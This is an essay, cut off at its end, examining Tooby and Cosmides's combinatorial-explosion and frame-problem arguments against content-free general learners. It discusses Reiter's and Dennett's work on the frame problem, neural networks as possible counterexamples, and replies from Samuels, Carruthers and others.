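# Combinatorial explosion and the frame problem as arguments against content-free general learners

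## Learning, relevance and the frame problem

Combinatorial explosion is the exponential growth in the number of alternatives as choices are added. Ten yes-or-no choices allow about a thousand combinations, and thirty allow about a billion. The frame problem, as most philosophers use the term, is the difficulty of finding what matters to a decision without examining everything one knows. In 1992 the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides used both problems to argue against the idea that the human mind is a general-purpose learner that starts out more or less blank. They argued that a content-free learner, whose starting structure contains nothing about any particular subject, would have too many possibilities to search and no way to tell which mattered. They concluded that the mind must come with a good deal of structure suited to particular problems.

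Computer scientists have since built learners that seem to be counterexamples. A neural network starts training with random weights, yet a handful of general methods have produced networks that write grammatical English, label photographs and play Go better than any person. These networks may escape the argument, or they may get the structure they need from another source, such as the engineers who designed them or the people who wrote the text they learn from.

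### Why data never fix a rule

Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, because each number doubles the one before. But the gaps between the numbers are 2 and 4, and if the next gap is 6, the next number is 14. Both rules have simple formulas, 2ⁿ and n² − n + 2, where n is the position in the sequence. They agree on the first three numbers and differ at the fourth.

Seeing the fourth term would rule out at least one of them but would not settle the rule. Adding any multiple of (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to 2ⁿ gives a rule that still fits 2, 4, 8, because the product is zero at the first three positions. At the fourth position the product is 6, so the choice of multiple can make the fourth term any number. Adding 14 times the product, for example, makes it 16 + 84 = 100. Once the fourth term is known, a further factor of (n − 4) keeps that term fixed and lets the fifth be any number.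 However long the list grows, infinitely many rules fit it and disagree about the next term. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of rules by data.

A learner's hypothesis space is the set of all rules it could adopt. Suppose this space contains every sequence of ten whole numbers below 100. Once the learner has seen 2, 4 and 8, there are 100⁷ sequences left, and each of the 100 possible fourth terms appears in the same number of them. A learner that gives every hypothesis equal weight therefore learns nothing about the fourth term from the first three, or about the tenth from the first nine.

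Anything that learns has to favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well, and whatever makes it do so is called its inductive bias. The bias may exclude some hypotheses entirely, as when the hypothesis space contains only doubling-type rules, or it may just rank some above others, such as short formulas above long ones. A preference for short formulas applies to planets as readily as to verbs, so a content-free learner can have one. The dispute is over whether such general biases are enough.

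How short a rule is, though, depends on the concepts used to state it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1954 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* retells. A thing is "grue" if it is green and the date is before some future time t, or blue and the date is after t. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue. "All emeralds are grue" is no longer than "all emeralds are green" and fits the evidence as well, but it predicts blue emeralds after t. English speakers find grue contrived because they need a date to define it in terms of green and blue, but someone who had grown up with grue and its mirror image would need a date to define green. A preference for simple rules therefore depends on a prior stock of concepts, which a learner has to get from somewhere.

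Hardly anyone now defends a learner with no starting structure. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett treated it as common ground that a truly blank slate could learn nothing. He added that some information must be inborn, though almost no particular piece of information has to be. People can therefore still disagree about how much starting structure a learner needs and what kind.

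### Gradient training and the transformer

Gradient training is the usual way of fitting a neural network to data. A network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights. The smallest possible case has one weight, w, and predicts the next number in a sequence by multiplying the last one by w. If w starts at 1.5, the formula predicts 3 after 2, where the right answer is 4, so the squared error is 1. The slope of that error with respect to w is −4, so the error falls as w rises. The training program therefore raises w by a small multiple of the slope's size. With a multiple of 0.05, w becomes 1.7 and the prediction improves to 3.4. Many such steps bring w to 2, and the formula then continues 2, 4, 8 with 16. It could not have produced 14, because no single value of w turns 2 into 4 and 8 into 14, so the choice of formula ruled out that answer before training began. A large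 network has billions of weights, and typically a great many settings of them fit the same examples. Which setting the training reaches depends on the initial weights, the form of the formula and the steps taken, so training can favor some settings over others even if nobody has written that preference down.

The transformer is the network design behind current language models. It takes in a sequence of items, usually words or pieces of words, and represents each by a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, every position's list is updated with information from other positions, and a calculation called attention determines how much each one contributes. In a model that writes text, the list at the last position yields a probability for every possible next item, and gradient training slightly adjusts all the model's weights to make the actual next item more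 probable. The design includes nothing specific to nouns, verbs or people, and engineers have applied close relatives of it to images and sound. On its face, it is about as close to a content-free learner as anyone has built.

### The narrow frame problem

The older of the two problems called "the frame problem" is a puzzle about logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, were trying to describe actions in formal logic so that a computer could prove that a plan would work. One of their plans was to telephone somebody by looking up the number and then dialing it. The proof failed because nothing in the description stated that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking in the phone book.

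The number of statements needed to describe what actions leave unchanged grows quickly with the number of objects. Suppose a room holds a cup, a chair and a lamp, each with a colour and a position, and a robot can paint or move any of them. There are six facts and six possible actions, and each action changes one fact. Six statements describe all the changes, but describing what stays the same takes thirty more. For example, painting the cup doesn't change its position, the chair's colour or the lamp's colour. With ten objects, there are 20 statements of change and 380 of no change.

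General statements shorten the list, since one sentence can declare that moving any object leaves the colour of every object unchanged. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a domain with M actions and N properties still needs almost M × N of these no-change statements, or frame axioms, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. A blanket law such as "Whatever is blue stays blue" cannot replace them because, as Dennett points out, it is false, and it would rule out a robot painting a blue object red.

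We would like to assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Classical logic can't treat this as a default, because adding a premise to a classical proof never cancels its conclusion. Here a new fact sometimes should: if someone moved the cup into a pot of paint, we should no longer conclude that its colour is unchanged. *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (Lifschitz, 2015) traces one solution, which the logician Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980. Under Reiter's rule, roughly, if Alice was in the room before, and assuming that she is still there contradicts nothing else, we conclude that she is still there. When Bob walks in, we can still conclude that Alice is inside, but not that Bob is outside, because the fact that he entered contradicts that assumption.

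For some years Reiter's rule looked doubtful. McCarthy had tried a related scheme that kept the number of abnormal changes as small as possible, and in 1987 two researchers at Yale found a counterexample. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. McCarthy's scheme allowed a history in which the gun unloads itself for no reason and Fred survives. Lifschitz credits the recovery of Reiter's rule to the discovery that the programming language Prolog already handled "not" in much the way the rule required, so researchers could test it on working programs.

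Reiter also found a solution inside classical logic. For each property, he used one statement covering every action that can bring it about or end it. For example, a block is on the table after an action exactly when the action put it there, or it was already there and the action did not remove it. This takes about N statements instead of M × N. According to lecture notes from York University, this solves the representational problem when actions have definite outcomes, which excludes flipping a coin. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes this from an inferential problem. Even with a compact description, a program may still have to carry each unchanged fact forward one at a time. Thielscher offers a formalism for that problem as well. The narrow frame problem therefore has workable solutions, and logicians have largely moved on to other questions.

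### The relevance problem

All of these solutions start from a description in which a person has already specified what each action affects. Dennett's essay is about a machine that has to work this out for itself. A robot called R1 has its spare battery on a wagon, in a room with a time bomb. R1 calculates that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out, and does so. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has this fact in its memory but doesn't infer that the bomb will come out too. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. It has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working out how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their next robot, R2D1, can tag implications as relevant or irrelevant and ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding to a list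 of thousands of implications to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

R2D1 fails because it has to reach an implication before it can dismiss it, so the sorting takes as much time as it was meant to save. A working robot would have to ignore most of what it knows, and ignore the right things, without first checking each one. Logic is an awkward tool for this. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's observation that adding axioms only permits more theorems, so axioms about relevance leave all the old unwanted conclusions in place and add new ones about their irrelevance.

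Knowing more would not help the robots. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that knows the exact probability of everything, such as 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves. The robot still has to find the relevant probability before the bomb goes off. Dennett concludes that the frame problem is different from the problem of induction, since a learner could have all the right rules and still fail to apply the right one when needed. In 1991 the philosopher James Fetzer instead treated the frame problem as an instance of the problem of induction, which Hayes disputed. Dennett seems to be right about machines that store their knowledge in one place and consult it from another. The distinction between having knowledge and using it is less clear for a neural network, because each step of gradient training adjusts both.

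A designer would struggle to write down what is relevant to what, because the answer depends on the task. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, the bare patch of shelf matters instead. The robot therefore has to recognise the context before it can apply a rule about relevance, and recognising a context means picking out its relevant features. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of early AI, thought this led to an infinite regress.

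The popular remedy at the time was to give the machine stereotyped situations, which Minsky called frames and Roger Schank called scripts. In a familiar setting, the machine checks the usual features and assumes that the rest is normal. Dennett grants that this works well as long as the world fits the stereotype. When it does not, the machine continues with inappropriate behavior, like an insect following an instinct, until a human designer adds a provision for whatever caused the failure. The relevance problem remains in such a system because the designer has only solved a set of cases in advance.

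Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to popularise the wider use of the term, thought that no batch of cases would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out the two claims behind this view, both from his 1983 book of the same name. First, any belief may bear on any other. In principle, Fodor wrote, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if someone can think of the connection. Second, a belief's plausibility depends on the whole system of beliefs around it. Whether a hypothesis counts as conservative, for example, depends on how much else one would have to give up to accept it, which can't be judged from the hypothesis alone.

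Fodor thought perception avoids the frame problem. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing opposite ways still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Vision seems to use a limited store of information and ignore the person's other beliefs, so it has less to search. Thinking is not restricted in this way. Fodor (1985) maintained in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* that the higher a mental process is, the more it depends on combining information from domains that look unrelated.

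The philosopher Richard Samuels has argued that a system can have access to an entire database without reading all of it, so thinking does not necessarily have to search everything. For example, a web search engine given the words "banana" and "mandolin" can find the pages that mention both in a fraction of a second. Fodor therefore did not show that a computer cannot reason globally. People can reason globally but often overlook things, which lowers the standard that a machine would have to meet. However, the search engine needs a user to supply the two words, and a fast index does not explain how a mind comes to think of bananas and mandolins together, which was Fodor's puzzle.

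Both problems still go by the same name, though Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' versions only superficially related to the original. Tooby and Cosmides use the term in the wider sense, as do some recent tests of language models. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave 13 models ten facts about a city, including a park in bloom and an apartment building close to collapse, and asked which should influence the route to the library. Several commercial models scored consistently well. This task tests relevance and involves no frame axioms, and it is easy by Fodor's standards because the prompt had already limited the candidates to ten facts.

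Much of the frame problem's force in philosophy came from the assumption that a mind stores sentence-like beliefs and draws inferences from them. A trained network stores no such sentences and needs no frame axioms. But its next action must still depend on the bomb and not on the colour of the walls, and something in its design, training or data has to make that happen.

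## The argument of Tooby and Cosmides

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argue against a picture of the mind that they believe anthropologists, sociologists and most psychologists had shared for about a century. They call it the Standard Social Science Model. On this picture, babies everywhere start life with the same few drives and a capacity to learn. Adults differ a great deal from place to place, so whatever organises an adult's mind must come from the surrounding culture. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz compared the mind to a computer that gets its programs from outside, and he dismissed the blank slate as a position that no serious person held. Tooby and Cosmides reply that social scientists had merely exchanged the blank slate for blank procedures, meaning kinds of learning and reasoning that work the same way on every subject. They admit that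 their account of the model leaves out many qualifications and dissenters.

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby give modus ponens and Bayes's rule as examples of content-free procedures. Modus ponens is the rule of logic that derives "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", whatever P and Q are about. Bayes's rule calculates the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence, and it works for both medical diagnosis and card games. Both rules are useful, but Cosmides and Tooby think a mind with nothing else could do hardly anything.

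### The steps

The 1992 chapter presents the argument across a dozen pages, and Cosmides and Tooby (1994) condensed part of it into a paragraph in *Origins of domain specificity*. Below is a rough outline of the combined argument, with a note after each step on the kind of support it has.

1. Each further choice multiplies the number of things a creature could do, so the total grows exponentially. (Arithmetic.)
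2. Only a minute share of these possibilities would turn out well. (Empirical.)
3. No mind or machine can examine them all in the time it has, so it must reject most of them unexamined. (Logical, given any realistic limit on speed.)
4. What the senses take in fits infinitely many descriptions of the world, so data alone cannot do the rejecting. (Logical.)
5. The wider a class of problems is, the fewer methods work on all of them. (Logical.)
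6. The methods that work on every subject are too weak to cut the possibilities down at a bearable cost. (Empirical, and dependent on what AI had managed by 1992.)
7. Something besides data and general methods must therefore do the cutting, and it must be in place before learning starts. (Logical, if learning could not itself produce it.)
8. Any system that solves real problems therefore starts out with domain-specific structure. Natural selection supplies it to organisms, and programmers supply it to machines. (The conclusion.)

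Nearly all of the argument depends on the claim that general methods are too weak. In 1994 Cosmides and Tooby presented this claim as almost true by definition, because a domain-general system has no content to guide it and so "must evaluate all alternatives it can define". That doesn't follow, since a general method can skip most of the alternatives. The one-weight network that learned to continue 2, 4, 8 followed the slope of the error instead of trying every value of w, and it would have made the same calculation if the numbers had been rainfall or rents. We need experiments to find out whether a general method skips the right alternatives on hard problems. For evidence on this, the 1992 chapter relies on the experience of AI researchers, who had kept finding general systems too weak for real tasks.

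Cosmides and Tooby give two more reasons why general mechanisms could not have guided a hunter-gatherer's behavior. Neither depends on the number of alternatives, so unlimited computing power would not help. First, no single measure of success covers everything. A creature should help its relatives but avoid having sex with them, so it can't learn how to treat them from one general signal of error. Second, many effects on reproduction take generations to appear. Nobody can see within a lifetime whether she has helped her brother slightly too much, although natural selection acts on the difference over thousands of generations.

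### A hundred behaviours a minute

A general-purpose mind appeals to people because it sounds flexible, but Tooby and Cosmides distinguish two kinds of flexibility. One is the ability to vary in any way at all, as a lump of clay can take any shape. They think most sequences of behaviour would kill an animal within hours, days or weeks, so an animal that varied its behaviour this freely would soon die. The useful kind is the ability to vary in ways that suit the circumstances, which requires what they call a guidance system.

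Tooby and Cosmides use an example to show how many sequences of action a person has to choose from. Suppose a person can do one of 100 things each minute, such as raising an arm, tossing a book or saying "Havel". After two minutes there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible sequences, after three a million, and after six a trillion. After an hour there are 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, which they call "a truly unimaginable number". The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A computer that had checked a trillion sequences a second since the Big Bang would still not have finished those for the first fifteen minutes.

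No one could check this many sequences, and a person with a thousand specialised instincts faces the same 10¹²⁰ as a person with none. Tooby and Cosmides accept that any system must be "precluding without complete consideration" nearly all of the branches. The example shows that something has to prune the branches, but it doesn't establish what does so.

The number of possible sequences also doesn't determine by itself how hard the search is. If one sequence in a hundred were good enough, a person choosing at random would need about a hundred tries, however many sequences there were. Tooby and Cosmides maintain that successful sequences are a tiny fraction of the total. This is plausible for a month in the wild, but their count covers only an hour, and the claim is much less plausible for an hour in an armchair.

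The length of a search also depends on whether a near miss looks different from a complete failure. A lock with ten dials, each with ten digits, has ten billion settings. If the lock gives no sign until all ten digits are right, a thief needs about five billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its right digit, a hundred tries are enough, and the thief needs only the general habit of keeping whatever produced a click. The image of islands in a sea corresponds to the lock that doesn't click. Tooby and Cosmides don't show that most real problems lack this kind of feedback, though their separate point about effects that take generations to appear would cover some of them.

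### Too many meanings

The second part of the argument applies even to an infinitely fast learner. Tooby and Cosmides point out that infinitely many states of the world could have produced whatever a creature sees or hears, and they mention words, scenes and grammars as examples. If a father points at a passing dog and says a word his daughter has never heard, it could mean "dog", "animal", "fur", "running", that particular dog, or anything that is a dog before Tuesday and a teapot afterwards. In vision, an object ten centimetres tall and one metre away takes up as much of the view as an object one metre tall and ten metres away, and so does every other object with the same ratio of height to distance. Any finite collection of sentences also fits infinitely many grammars, much as the sequence 2, 4, 8 fits infinitely many rules.

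Researchers in several fields had already described this difficulty in their own terms. Linguists called it the poverty of the stimulus, developmental psychologists wrote of a need for constraints on induction, and perception researchers said that the stimulus "underdetermines" its interpretation. Tooby and Cosmides treat all of these, along with combinatorial explosion, as one major obstacle to general learners.

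But the two strands of the argument raise different problems. The 100 behaviours produce a finite list of alternatives that would take too long to search, and more computing power might help with that. More time would not help the girl choose among the rival meanings of the new word, since all of them fit what she has heard so far. She needs either more evidence or a preference among the meanings, and more evidence will always leave some rivals that fit.

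A learner must therefore have an inductive bias. Whether that bias must be about specific content, such as words, surfaces or grammar, is a separate question, but Tooby and Cosmides tend to treat the two as one. They write that a blank-slate system, by definition, "must entertain all possible hypotheses equally", but a content-free learner can still prefer short formulas to long ones. Goodman's grue problem makes it doubtful whether that preference would favour "dog" over "dog until Tuesday".

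Evidence about babies bears on this more directly than logic does. Cosmides and Tooby cite experiments in which babies less than ten minutes old turned towards face-like patterns but not towards scrambled versions of them. At two and a half months, babies treated any connected surface that moved as a unit as one object, whatever its colour or texture, and were surprised when one solid thing seemed to pass through another. The newborns are better evidence because the older babies had had more time to learn. The experiments suggest that people begin with some domain-specific preferences, but they can't show that a learner without those preferences would fail.

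### Why general methods are few

Tooby and Cosmides argue that a creature could not manage with general methods alone. They start from the frog, whose eye contains a simple bug detector. The detector works because insects share features that most other animals and objects lack. A detector for animals in general would have fewer shared features to use, and a detector for objects would have fewer still.

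A method that works on every problem in a class also works on every problem in any narrower class within it. Widening a class can therefore shrink the set of methods that work on all of it, but can never add to that set. If the class includes every problem in every conceivable universe, the only methods left are those that don't rely on anything in particular being true. Tooby and Cosmides rightly call this result logically inevitable.

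The argument proves less than Tooby and Cosmides want, because a shorter list of methods may still contain a very good one. They themselves describe several general methods as very useful, including rejecting propositions that evidence contradicts, associating things with one another, and readjusting after seeing the consequences of an action. Gradient training is arguably a form of the last.

A learner also doesn't have to work in every conceivable universe. The assumption that neighbouring points in a picture usually have similar colours is false in many imaginable worlds, but it is true in ours, and it holds for faces, trees and handwriting alike. Many assumptions are, like this one, broader than the bug detector's but not empty like pure logic, and the fact about sets doesn't show how far a learner could get with them.

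Tooby and Cosmides also reply that a mind with specialised methods can keep the general ones. When it sees a face, it can apply its methods for faces, its methods for objects and its general habit of forming associations, all at once. They conclude that a mixed mind can do everything a purely general mind can do, as well or better. This seems right as long as the mind can tell which methods suit the case. If it applies its face methods to clouds, for example, they may do harm.

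People are an awkward case for the argument because they solve many problems that their ancestors never met. The !Kung San hunters of southern Africa, for example, poison their arrows with the larvae of one local kind of beetle, and no evolved program could contain that fact. Cosmides and Tooby call the ability behind such discoveries improvisational intelligence. They concede that it is a deep puzzle, since they hold that every increase in generality "exponentially increases the computational cost". To solve it, they propose a bundle of many specialised mechanisms that sort a situation into a few relevant parts. More general mechanisms can then work on those parts without having to consider too many possibilities.

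Tooby and Cosmides therefore allow general mechanisms, provided that specialised ones surround them. They would expect a general learning rule to work at the centre of a system that engineers have filled with knowledge about its task. To refute them, the rule would have to work in a system with no such knowledge in any of its parts.

### Frames and the frame problem

Tooby and Cosmides call the missing ingredient a "frame". A frame sorts a situation into kinds of things, specifies how they are related, and supplies possible actions, a goal and a way to tell success from failure. In one of the two frames they describe, the object frame, the world consists of empty space and solid bodies that hold together, move as units and can't pass through each other. In the other, the coalition frame, people belong to one of two sides, and each side coordinates to get something that the other is trying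 to prevent. A frame also determines in advance what is relevant. A football match fits both frames, but the colour of a defender's shirt is the first thing to look at when using the coalition frame and makes no difference in the object frame, where he is just a heavy body on a certain path.

Even logic has a frame on their account, consisting of propositions, truth values and rules of inference. It is just a very thin one.

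The term "frame problem" came from AI, where McCarthy and Hayes had used it for a problem unrelated to Minsky's frames. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* introduced those frames some years later, to represent stock situations such as a child's birthday party. Tooby and Cosmides combine the two ideas, defining the frame problem as the consistent failure of systems that lack rich enough frames to solve real problems. They say that AI researchers use the term this way.

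Their definition merges the narrow frame problem, the relevance problem and the need for some knowledge or bias before learning can begin. A system can solve one of these and still have the others. Reiter's compact statements deal with the narrow problem, but R2D1 would still be outside the room listing things to ignore. The robot with exact probabilities for everything has plenty of knowledge but can't find the relevant probability in time. The girl who hears a new word has few facts to sift but still needs a bias.

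The definition also makes one of their claims too easy. If the frame problem is whatever goes wrong in systems without frames, then frames solve it by definition. The definition does not settle whether a system could start without frames and form them as it learns. Tooby and Cosmides say it could not, and they need a separate argument for that.

There is still some reason to treat the problems together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fodor's invented category of "fridgeons". A particle is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on, so turning the fridge off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. A robot that had fridgeons among its categories could not assume that most things stay as they are when it acts. Even solutions to the narrow problem therefore work only for an agent that already has a sensible set of categories, which is a large part of what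 Tooby and Cosmides mean by a frame.

Their evidence that frames must be present from the start comes mostly from the AI research of the time. They write that researchers had to build in a good deal of "innate knowledge" to make a program move a few toy blocks, and that the content-poor theories they opposed were inadequate even for picking up soda cans in a laboratory. Programmers gave their systems this knowledge either as specialised procedures or as stored descriptions of the task. The distinction matters because a general mechanism could consult stored descriptions. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, objects that evolutionary psychologists give no reason to prefer specialised mechanisms to the Library Model, a rival picture of the mind.

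### Computation, first content and new technology

In three places, Tooby and Cosmides make claims about what machines could or couldn't do. First, they concede that when a system knows little about its problem, the lack "can sometimes be compensated for" by a large increase in computation, though they don't explain when. They then argue that the number of alternatives increases exponentially with generality, so an unaided general mechanism could not solve a routine biological problem in the time an organism has, and usually could not solve it at all.

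How much the concession matters depends on whether the computation required really grows exponentially. With 100 choices a minute, a computer a million times faster can look only three minutes further ahead, because 100³ is a million. Faster machines are almost no help against a combinatorial explosion of this kind. If the computation grew with the square of the number of choices instead, the same computer could handle a thousand times as many. So if a network with no built-in content learns to solve a hard problem when given more computing power, either the computation did not grow exponentially for that learner or somebody supplied the missing structure in another way.

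The limit on an organism's time matters less for machines. A network can make a million mistakes overnight without harm, while a hunter learning about leopards doesn't have time for a million attempts and may not survive a mistake.

In Tooby and Cosmides's own theory, natural selection is a search that made up for a lack of knowledge with a large number of trials. It started with no information about faces, snakes or grammar. They call it a "hill-climbing process" that tests designs on millions of individuals over thousands of generations, and they credit it with every frame people have. This doesn't contradict their argument, which is about what one creature can learn in one life. But training a network is not obviously more like a life than like the evolution of a species. A training run can include more examples than any person ever sees, and it adjusts the whole system. If small improvements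 reduce the error, as small improvements in eyesight once helped animals to survive, training might find frames too.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that a learner can't get from the world what it needs to start learning from it, so the first domain-specific content "must be supplied initially by the architecture". This reasoning is sound for inductive bias in general, because a learner can't learn its first preference among hypotheses from data without already having a preference. But it doesn't follow that the first preference must be about a particular subject.

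A learner that starts with simple abilities might acquire richer structure. For example, a program that can only count symbols and look for repeated strings could be given a long text in an unknown script. It might find that one symbol, the space, appears every five or six places, and that the strings between spaces recur far more often than chance would allow. It would then have units much like words and could start counting which follow which, despite having started with no knowledge of language. Tooby and Cosmides would doubt that such a process could get very far, and perhaps it can't, but the regress they describe doesn't settle the question.

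Tooby and Cosmides were firmest in rejecting the hope that a new technology would show how a general-purpose mind could work. They complained that their opponents were always hoping for this, and that "a new candidate emerges every decade or so". Their list included wax impressions, telephone switching, digital computers and holograms. The latest candidate in 1992 was connectionism, the study of networks of simple units with adjustable connections, from which current neural networks descend. They predicted that it would fail as the others had, because the need for domain-specific content appears in every technology as "a logical inevitability".

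If the weakness of general learners were a logical inevitability, no experiment could count for or against it. Yet Tooby and Cosmides support the point with research on connectionist networks from 1988 to 1991, including a well-known dispute over whether a network could learn the English past tense. Those networks were small and learned from small sets of examples. Their results, along with decades of disappointment in AI, could reasonably be taken as a sign that general learners were weak. But that conclusion generalises from past results, so later results can overturn it.

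Tooby held to the prediction for decades. Tooby (2015) wrote in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that there can be "no master algorithm for general intelligence", and that such intelligence will not simply appear when machines have enough transistors. The iron law is that a program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. This goes further than the 1992 argument, in which general methods were weak but harmless. Tooby recommended building intelligence out of many "idiot savants", each brilliant in one area, and recognized that this design would need a way to judge when each of them helps. Making that judgement is itself a relevance problem, which Tooby thought evolution had solved for animals by testing whole bundles of programs together.

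A single network that learned many subjects by one procedure would look like a counterexample to the iron law. Tooby could answer that training had turned the network into a collection of specialised parts. That might well be true, but it would preserve only the claim that competent minds contain specialised structure, not the claim that they must start with it.

### Shell games

Tooby and Cosmides also address the reply that a learner can get its knowledge from other people. One of their rules for judging theories of the mind forbids "shell games", in which a theorist moves the problem from one person to another without solving it. They write, "If the blind lead the blind, there is no advantage to imitation." A theorist who credits a child's skills to imitation or conversation must therefore also explain how the people she learned from got correct information.

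Tooby and Cosmides had hunter-gatherers in mind, but their rule is easy to apply to a network that learns from human writing. The people who wrote the text had already sorted the world into objects, persons, sides and motives, and their sentences reflect that sorting. If a language model trained on those sentences writes sensibly about a football match, a follower of Tooby and Cosmides will say that it got the coalition frame from the writers, who inherited it. The model's success would therefore not refute the argument, even if its own starting structure contained nothing about teams.

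A learner *escapes* the argument if it starts with no domain-specific content, solves the problem with feasible resources, and nobody has supplied that content by another route. If the designers or the makers of the data did supply it, the result is a *relocation*, meaning that the content was still necessary but came from somewhere else.

The shell-game rule allows knowledge to come from experience as well as from genes. Some hunter once discovered that a certain beetle larva is poisonous, and the others copied him. This account satisfies the rule because it names a source, the hunter's experience. Much of the knowledge people write down may have accumulated this way, with many people each learning a little and passing it on. That leaves open the original dispute about how much of this learning depended on inherited frames.

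The rule would also make the argument unfalsifiable if applied too broadly, because any data worth learning from has structure. A critic could call the edges and surfaces in a photograph of a street smuggled content, but they are there because they were in the street. A learner that picks them up has learned from the world, which Tooby and Cosmides said a content-free learner could not do. However, if a person chose a photograph because it showed one dog in the middle of the frame, and then labelled it "dog", that person already had the category and did part of the sorting for the learner.

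## Replies from philosophers and AI theorists

Most philosophers and AI theorists who reject Tooby and Cosmides's conclusion agree that a learner needs some structure before it receives any data. They disagree about what that structure must contain and whether it must be divided into specialised parts.

### The library model

Samuels grants, for the sake of argument, that a content-free learner could not have survived in the Stone Age. But he finds two meanings of "domain-general" in Cosmides and Tooby's writing. Sometimes they mean any mechanism that isn't dedicated to one kind of problem, and sometimes they mean one that also has no inborn knowledge of any subject. Their argument shows at most that a mind without inborn knowledge would fail, but they conclude that a mind without specialised mechanisms would.

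The Library Model describes a mind with inborn knowledge of particular subjects but no specialised mechanisms for reasoning about them. It reasons the same way on every subject, consulting stores of knowledge about objects, numbers, other people and so on. Like books, these stores do nothing until the reasoning process uses them. Samuels allows that vision and language may have specialised mechanisms, so the model covers only the later stage, in which a person draws conclusions and decides what to believe.

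Samuels uses the model to answer all three of Cosmides and Tooby's reasons for thinking that general mechanisms would fail. The first is that what counts as a mistake differs from one area of life to another. But a general reasoner could be born knowing that sex with a brother is a mistake and that refusing to help him is often a mistake too. The second is that some facts take generations to show up. Cosmides and Tooby's example is the biologist William Hamilton's rule that natural selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the helper's loss. For full siblings the multiplier is one half, so the gain has to be more than twice the loss. Nobody could work this out by observing a sibling, but a general reasoner could be born with the formula. The third reason is combinatorial explosion, but inborn knowledge can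 cut down a search whether or not the mechanism doing it is specialised.

Cosmides and Tooby claim that "a jack of all trades is necessarily a master of none". Samuels agrees that this is true of a reasoner that treats every problem alike. But the reasoner in the Library Model treats problems differently because it consults different knowledge for each. Samuels knows of no argument that it would do worse than a set of specialised devices.

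It is hard to distinguish experimentally between a specialised mental device and a store of specialised knowledge. In one test, Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Most four-year-olds get this right. Samuels cites studies in which autistic teenagers and adults with normal IQs had considerable difficulty with it, while people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, routinely passed with IQs in the 50s and 60s. This could be because autism damages a specialised device for understanding minds and Williams syndrome spares it, but damage to a store of knowledge about minds would produce the same results. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objected that if autism were a lack of knowledge, teaching ought to cure it. Samuels replied that the damage might be to the part of the brain that holds such knowledge, in which case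 it could not store what was taught.

Tooby and Cosmides can fairly answer that they already allowed for some of this. In their 1994 conclusion, they call for mechanisms that have specialised procedures "or operate over domain-specific representations", and a library is full of such representations. So Samuels's reply defeats the claim that the mind must be a collection of hundreds of specialised computers, but it doesn't support the view that the mind can do without domain-specific content.

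Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, doubt that a library-style mind would have evolved even if it could solve every problem our ancestors faced, because it would also have had to solve them better than any rival design at the time. They discuss Shakey, an early robot that moved blocks around a set of rooms. Shakey planned with a version of the General Problem Solver, a program meant to apply one method to many kinds of problem, and its engineers supplied knowledge about rooms and blocks. It worked, so a general mechanism with the right knowledge need not be paralysed. But it was painfully slow, and its surroundings stayed still while it calculated. Later robots with a separate mechanism for each behaviour coped with ordinary, changing rooms. Wheeler and Atkinson offer this only as tentative evidence that specialised mechanisms would have outcompeted general ones. Their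 caution seems right, because all these robots did simple things and we can't infer from Shakey's speed how fast a general mechanism could be.

They also return to the relevance problem, which is a more serious difficulty for the library. The reasoner has to find the right book, and if it checks whether every book applies, it will run out of time, as R2D1 did.

### Searching without looking everywhere

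Carruthers argues from the limits on people's time and energy that the mind is made of modules, meaning specialised parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his 2006 book, he thinks a mental process can finish within those limits only if it cannot use some of the person's information. This restriction must therefore apply to every part of the mind, and he concludes that the mind is probably modular throughout.

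Samuels had pointed out the gap in this kind of argument in 2005. A process can have access to everything without reading it all, as the search engine for bananas and mandolins illustrates. Similarly, someone can find any name in a printed directory of a million names in about twenty steps by opening it in the middle, seeing which half the name is in, and repeating with that half.

A defender of Carruthers could reply that somebody had to put the names in order. Alphabetical order also helps only with some questions. To find a neighbour who owns a ladder, someone would have to ring everyone or already have a list of people with ladders. So Samuels is right that the mind doesn't need walls between its parts, but it does need an organisation that suits the questions it will face. He leaves open where that organisation comes from.

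Brooke-Wilson argued in 2023, according to the encyclopedia, that cutting a process off from information is neither necessary nor sufficient for finishing on time. It isn't sufficient because even a module with access to only 100 beliefs couldn't finish in any reasonable time if it had to check every combination of them for contradictions. There are about 10³⁰ combinations.

### Getting problems to the right specialist

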